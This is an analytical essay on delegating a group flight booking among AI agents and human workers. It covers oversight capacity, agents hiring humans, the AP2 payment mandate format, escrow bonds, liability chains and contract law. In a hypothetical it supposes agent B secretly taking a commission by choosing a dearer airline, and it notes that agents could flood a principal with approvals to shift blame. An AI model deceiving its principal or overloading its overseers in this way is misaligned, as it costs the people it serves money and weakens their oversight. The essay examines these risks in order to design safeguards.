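Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues want to know how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the task and on how much reliability matters compared with cost.

The available figures count how many agents people run, which is easier to measure than how many they supervise well. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 participants ran an average of 3.25 coding agents at once with a coordination tool, about one more than without it. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions open but reviews each comment himself when the work affects other teams.

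A rough upper limit is

number of agents = minutes available per hour ÷ (questions per agent per hour × minutes per question)

If the manager can spare ten minutes an hour and needs two minutes for each question, she can handle five agents that each ask once an hour. If each asks four times an hour, she can handle only one. She also has her own work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to both use the agent for her own purposes and judge whether its steps are accurate and safe.

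Sending her every doubtful decision could therefore make the trip less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. The paper didn't test real people, but its result fits the decline Anthropic measured.

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This approach works for a long job that someone can watch, but not for a ticket purchase that finishes in a second.

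### When an agent gives work to a person

A could send H the venue contract with the message "Check this by 5 p.m." An AI agent might need little more, but H has other work, gets tired and expects to be paid. A also can't start a second copy of H when H is busy.

H should know that A is an AI agent, which company it represents and which person there can answer questions. A should explain the reason for the check, for example that 12 people are travelling and the company is worried about the cancellation terms. The request should state the fee, including what H receives if the manager calls off the trip halfway through.

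H also needs to be able to refuse, for example if the contract is under foreign law or the deadline is too short to read it properly. If A lowers H's rating after a refusal, H isn't really free to say no. Because H may refuse, A needs to ask early enough to find someone else.

Many people already take instructions from software. In ride-hailing and logistics, algorithmic management systems use data about workers to assign and order tasks, set performance targets and enforce rules. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research that links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. The link doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the software rather than from low pay or insecure work. Even so, if A measured H by pages read per minute, H would have a reason to skim. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to avoid micromanaging people and to learn when not to interrupt them.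 They also suggest sometimes assigning work to a group or through a qualified human intermediary.

RentAHuman is a marketplace that lets agents hire strangers. It opened on 1 February 2026, and workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, co-founder Alexander Liteplo describes the idea as "turning humans into API's endpoints" (addresses that a program can call). The platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

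There is far less work than that number suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public jobs on 20 February, with a median price of $25 per worker and a median of 29 applications. Of the 37 jobs marked completed, 35 had no record of a worker filling a place. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 listings for actual tasks at the end of May, 404 of them already cancelled. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

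These listings don't show how often an AI agent is the one hiring. About a third of the February jobs arrived through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, and the site labelled all of these requesters "human". In May, 72 of the 779 listings carried an agent or bot label, and these came from only 20 displayed names. RentAHuman is therefore good evidence that software can post a job for a stranger to do, but not that agents often do so on their own.

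Workers, too, are unsure who is asking, and they often have to reveal a lot about themselves. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of the listings asked for proof of identity and 37.1% for photos. Workers also need to know what a job is for, since Mehta and Deshkumar found jobs that involved account fraud and impersonation. A doesn't need a photo of H, because a copy of the contract with comments is enough to show that H did the work.

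### Keeping the skill to take over

Suppose the company's travel coordinator used to book every trip, and A has booked them all for the past two years. Then a purchase stalls at nine tickets. The coordinator has 40 minutes to find a solution, but she hasn't read a fare rule since A took over.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the automation paradox in 1983. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle the hardest failures, but people learn to handle failures partly by doing the routine work. Tomašev and colleagues add that junior staff may never gain that experience, because the simple tasks they would have learned from are the ones agents are likely to take over first.

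DeepMind researchers suggest that a delegation system should occasionally give people tasks that it could have given to an agent. For junior staff, it would choose tasks at the edge of their ability and gradually withdraw the agent's help. The obvious objection, reflected in the headline of The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, is that the company would be paying people to do unnecessary work.

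The cost need not be large. Suppose the coordinator takes three hours to book a group trip, at €40 an hour, while B charges €60. If she books five of the company's 50 group trips a year, the company pays €300 more. The practice would cover that extra cost if it helped her prevent one €3,000 failure every ten years, but nobody knows whether it would. Tomašev and colleagues suggest the idea tentatively and report no test of it, and five ordinary bookings may teach her little about a rare emergency. Working through the log of an earlier failure might be better practice.

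The work also serves a purpose beyond practice if the company uses the result. Somebody has to book the trip anyway, and comparing the coordinator's flights with B's offer would show whether B still does a good job. An exercise whose result A throws away is much harder to justify. If the company would call a human travel agency in an emergency, it may not need to preserve the coordinator's skill at all. It makes sense to assign tasks for practice only where the company expects its own staff to step in, and to tell them that this is the reason.

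### The moral crumple zone

Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting human experts into delegation chains merely to absorb liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

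H could end up in this position without anyone intending it. Suppose A sends H a 40-page contract at 4.40 p.m. and asks for an answer by 5 p.m. H approves it, and a clause on page 31 later costs the company €5,000. H's approval is on record, but A set the deadline. The manager would be in much the same position if the wrong return date was in the 41st of 48 prompts.

A person has real control only if she has the relevant facts, enough time and skill to judge them, and the power to say no. The audit log should therefore record what the screen showed her, how long she had to decide, and how many other requests she received that hour. The company could then tell whether she ignored a clear warning or A made it hard to notice.

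One remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose could make the problem worse. A "liability firebreak" is a point in a long chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and get new authority from the principal. If each approval moves some of the responsibility to the manager, B's owner is better off when B stops to ask. B then has a reason to ask her about far more than she can read, so A should send back any question that B could have settled under its contract.

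## Settling payment, liability and disputes

The trip requires paying the airline €8,640 for the tickets and B €60 for its work. The airline wants to be paid before it issues anything and to be able to show later that the manager agreed. B needs assurance that its fee will arrive, and the manager wants her money back if the tickets are wrong. Current payment protocols meet the airline's needs fairly well but do little for B or the manager.

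### What the manager signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a merchant check that a buyer authorised her agent's purchase. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or spend. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, and adds a receipt for each:

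| Record | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The tickets and the price | The airline | The airline, when the order comes back |
| Checkout Mandate | Approval of that checkout | The manager, or A within limits she has signed | The airline |
| Payment Mandate | The payee, the amount and the card | The manager, or A within limits she has signed | The card provider, the card network and the airline's payment processor |
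| Checkout Receipt | Whether the airline accepted the order | The airline | Anyone investigating a dispute |
| Payment Receipt | Whether the payment succeeded | The payment processor | Anyone investigating a dispute |

If the manager is available, she sees the final checkout and signs both mandates herself. If she isn't, the purchase works like this:

1. A drafts two "open" mandates that contain limits instead of a specific purchase. An approval screen shows them to the manager, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example. The screen must run on ordinary code, because a language model could misstate what she is signing.
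2. The agents find flights, and the airline signs a checkout for them.
3. A signs two "closed" mandates for this checkout. Both contain a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
4. A sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the card provider. The provider checks them against each other and returns a payment token.
5. A sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the airline, which confirms that the order is unchanged and within the manager's limits, then starts the payment.
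6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. It and the airline then return signed receipts.

The flights are non-refundable, so the manager should sign the final checkout herself. Open mandates are better suited to purchases that someone can cancel.

### What the airline can prove later

If the manager denies agreeing to the purchase, the airline can produce the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, and the payment companies can produce their own mandate and receipt. An investigator recomputes the checkout's fingerprint, confirms that both mandates contain it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. These checks show that nobody has changed the order since the approval.

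AP2 allows the company that supplies an agent to sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. Such a signature is weaker evidence that the manager herself approved, because in a dispute between her and A's supplier, the main evidence of her consent could be the supplier's own signature.

The records can also help the manager. In a sample checkout from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant signs a return policy along with the price. If the airline signed "refundable", it can't later claim that the fare was non-refundable. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a court or card company should use them.

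### Fitting €9,000 into a mandate

The limits listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for each payment, a total budget, permitted payees and permitted dates. An open mandate for one passenger's ticket could look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 75000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
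      "allowed": [ { "id": "(airline's ID)", "name": "(airline)" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(fingerprint of the open Checkout Mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(A's public key)" },
  "exp": "(17:00 on 2 November 2026)"
}
```

The maximum is 75000 because the specification defines this limit in cents. But its example of the same field has a maximum of 100.50, and its example of a total budget is 1000.00 with no mention of cents. If A writes 900000 for a budget of €9,000 and the card provider reads the number as euros, the limit becomes €900,000.

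For a group order, A can cap the whole payment at €9,000, but AP2 has no standard limit on the price of each item, so eleven tickets at €700 and one at €1,300 would pass.

A also can't easily spread one open mandate over 12 separate orders. A Payment Mandate can permit repeated payments up to a total budget, which somebody has to track. But the general rules forbid an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the merchant or card provider rejected the previous attempt, and AP2's check on a list of items doesn't support splitting the list between checkouts.

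The safest arrangement is 12 pairs of mandates, with each pair capped at €750. Total spending then can't exceed €9,000, even if nobody keeps a running count. If a ticket costs €840, the airline or the card provider can return an error that brings the manager back to approve that purchase herself.

None of the standard limits covers arrival times. A could list the acceptable flights, but only if it already knows them. Someone could also define a new limit, "lands by 09:30", but it would work only if the airline's software supported it.

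The mandate also names A's key, so C can't use it. According to AP2, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current specification doesn't cover this. C would have to prepare the order and send the airline's signed checkout up the chain for A to approve. This is slower than letting C buy directly, but A can check the flights before anyone pays.

AP2 is still at version 0.2. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, has taken over its further standardisation.

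### UCP and x402

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) standardises the steps around a payment, such as finding products and building an order. When it carries AP2's mandates, the buyer's signature covers the merchant's signed checkout, according to UCP. Tomašev and colleagues think UCP would need significant extension for work that isn't a retail purchase, such as H's check of the venue contract.

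AP2 authorises payments but doesn't move money. x402 handles the payment itself, as Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* explains. Under x402, a server replies to a request with a price and the web response code 402, which means "payment required". The client then pays and repeats the request. C could use x402 to buy a single fare lookup for two cents, an amount too small for most card payments.

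### When to pay and how money comes back

A valid mandate shows that A had permission to pay, but it doesn't show that the work was good. In February 2026, when AP2 was at version 0.1, Tomašev and colleagues noted that it couldn't check the quality of work. They also found no escrow, no payment by milestone and no clawback (a built-in way to take money back). Version 0.2 has no fields for any of these. A Payment Mandate can set a payment date, but the date doesn't depend on whether the tickets are right.

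A can work around part of this by signing the mandate for B's €60 only after checking the tickets with the airline. B then has to trust A to pay, but if A pays first, A has to trust B to do the work. Escrow solves this by having a third party, or a program on a blockchain, hold the €60 until the agreed evidence arrives. Escrow doesn't help with the €8,640, because the airline won't issue tickets while somebody else holds its money.

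If the tickets are wrong, the manager has to rely on the airline's refund rules or dispute the charge with her card company. A signed mandate could make that dispute harder to win, since it is evidence that she authorised the payment.

For disputes over the work itself, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegatee put a bond into escrow before starting. The work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching bond. If software can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error discovered after the period affects only the delegatee's reputation. A one-week period would be too short for the tickets B issues on 2 November, because the staff might not notice a mistake until they travel on the 17th.

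### How large a bond has to be

Tomašev and colleagues don't explain how to set the size of a bond. Suppose B could earn a secret €200 commission by choosing a dearer airline, and A would catch it 10% of the time. If B loses both the commission and the bond when caught, cheating has no expected gain when

(chance of being caught) × bond ≥ (chance of escaping) × gain

so the bond must be at least 0.9 × €200 ÷ 0.1 = €1,800. If B keeps the commission even when caught, the figure rises to €2,000. Better checking reduces it quickly:

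| Chance of catching B | Smallest bond that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | €3,800 |
| 10% | €1,800 |
| 50% | €200 |
| 90% | €22 |

A €1,800 bond is a heavy burden for a job that pays €60. If B's 40 customers each have one job open, B has €72,000 tied up. At 10% annual interest, holding one bond for 30 days costs about €15. If the panel wrongly rules against an honest agent in 2% of jobs, the agent loses another €36 per job on average. Together these costs take up €51 of the €60 fee. A large company can borrow cheaply and absorb a few bad rulings, but a small honest one may be unable to take part.

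The matching bond can also discourage valid complaints. If A risks €1,800 to recover a €60 fee, it should challenge B only when it is at least 97% sure of winning.

A bond large enough to deter cheating may still be too small to compensate the manager. A €1,800 bond covers about a fifth of the ticket price, and no bond prevents honest mistakes. It makes more sense for A to check the airline's records and ask for a modest bond than to rely on a large one.

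### Who pays if C books the wrong month

Suppose A and B let C buy the tickets directly. B asks for flights departing on 17 November, but C buys 12 non-refundable tickets for 17 December. An AI agent has no money of its own, so any compensation must come from the companies that operate the agents.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the chain of contracts. The manager's company claims from A's operator, which claims from B's operator, which claims from C's. This is practical for the manager, who may never have heard of C, but each company can recover only what its contract allows and the other company can pay.

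If C's operator has only €500 left, the €8,640 loss could fall in very different places:

| Limits in the contracts | C's operator pays | B's operator pays | A's operator pays | The manager's company loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €500 | €8,140 | €0 | €0 |
| B's operator owes A's at most €1,000 | €500 | €500 | €7,640 | €0 |
| A's operator also owes the manager's company at most €100 | €100 | €0 | €0 | €8,540 |

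In the last row, the limit in A's contract also limits what the operators further down the chain have to pay. A's operator has lost only €100, so that is all it can claim from B's operator, and B's can claim no more from C's. The company whose agent made the mistake pays €100, even though it could have paid €500.

At a liability firebreak, B's operator could accept all losses further down the chain. If it promises this directly to the manager's company, her company recovers the full €8,640 despite the limits in A's contract and C's lack of money. If it makes the promise only to A's operator, her company still recovers just €100.

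The promise is also worthless if B's operator can't pay either, so A should ask for proof of insurance or money in reserve. B will also charge for the promise. Its failures cost €90 per trip on average, according to the figures A used to compare bids. That is more than B's whole fee, so B would need to charge at least €150 to break even. The manager might still prefer paying that to a small chance of losing thousands.

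If B instead asks the manager before it hires C, she can refuse, but asking her doesn't provide any money to pay for a mistake. If she approves C and accepts the risk, a mistake by C costs her company at least €8,140. B should therefore tell her that C's operator has few assets and who will pay if C fails. If she approves only the use of C, B should still be bound by its contract.

### What the law says about contracts made by software

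In the United States, a company can be bound by a contract that its software made. Under section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, explicitly allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions.

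Both laws define an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses, and neither makes the software responsible. Whether a particular purchase binds the manager's company still depends on general rules about attribution and authority. A signed mandate should help the company, because an airline that could see that a purchase exceeded the manager's limits would find it hard to argue that it relied on A's authority.

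The state law also lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the system offered no chance to correct them. This rule covers a person who types the wrong date on an airline's website, but it doesn't clearly cover someone whose own agent chose the wrong date.

European Union law is less specific. Article 9 of the 2000 Electronic Commerce Directive requires member states to allow contracts by electronic means, but it doesn't mention software that acts without human review. National law decides who is bound by a contract that such software makes. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking (X ZR 37/12), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the meaning of a customer's entry depends on how a person would reasonably understand it, not on how the airline's computer would process it.

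The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, not ordinary travel booking. The Act doesn't set rules on who compensates whom for a bad contract. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it provides compensation to individuals for injury and for certain damage to property or data, so a company couldn't use it to recover the cost of useless tickets. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

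In both places, the manager's company should expect the airline to hold it to a purchase its agent had authority to make. The company would have to recover the loss through its contract with A's operator, so the limits in that contract matter more than any AI-specific rule.

### Recording the terms and settling disputes

When A and B agree on a job in seconds, they may leave no clear record of whose terms or which country's law applied. To address this, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute settlement, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) with the company Integra Ledger on 24 June 2026. B's operator could use it to publish its terms, governing law and preferred way of settling disputes where A can find them before agreeing. The protocol then makes a fingerprint of the terms and ties it to the payment, according to National Law Review's *AAA Launches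 AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*.

If B's operator later produces terms with a lower limit on liability, the fingerprint won't match. But LCP doesn't determine whether the agreement is enforceable, and an accurately recorded contract can still limit compensation to €100. A's software should therefore read the terms and reject any that fall below a minimum set by the manager's company.

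An operator needs only a web server to adopt LCP, and the licence is open. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) names 17 founding contributors besides the two organisations that launched it, including Google, IBM, Wayfair and many blockchain companies. The list shows support for the standard but doesn't show that anyone has used it in real transactions. The AAA also has an interest in LCP's success, since it could receive more cases if more contracts specify arbitration.

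The AAA has begun to prepare for such cases. In July 2026 it launched a panel for disputes over blockchains, digital assets and smart contracts (American Arbitration Association, *AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). It also has an AI arbitrator that drafts decisions for a human arbitrator to review. The AI arbitrator was initially limited to construction disputes between two parties who had both opted in, decided from documents alone (Didia, *Practical Exposure to AI*, 2026). The AAA plans to extend it to other areas, including commercial cases.

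When liability follows the contracts, a two-party process fits because each claim is between two companies. But separate hearings can reach conflicting conclusions. One arbitrator might decide that A's operator owes the manager's company for the wrong tickets, while another decides that B's operator owes A's operator nothing because A's instructions were unclear. A's operator would then bear the whole loss, even if C made the mistake. The contracts could avoid this by letting one arbitrator hear all the claims together, but every company in the chain would have to agree before the work starts.
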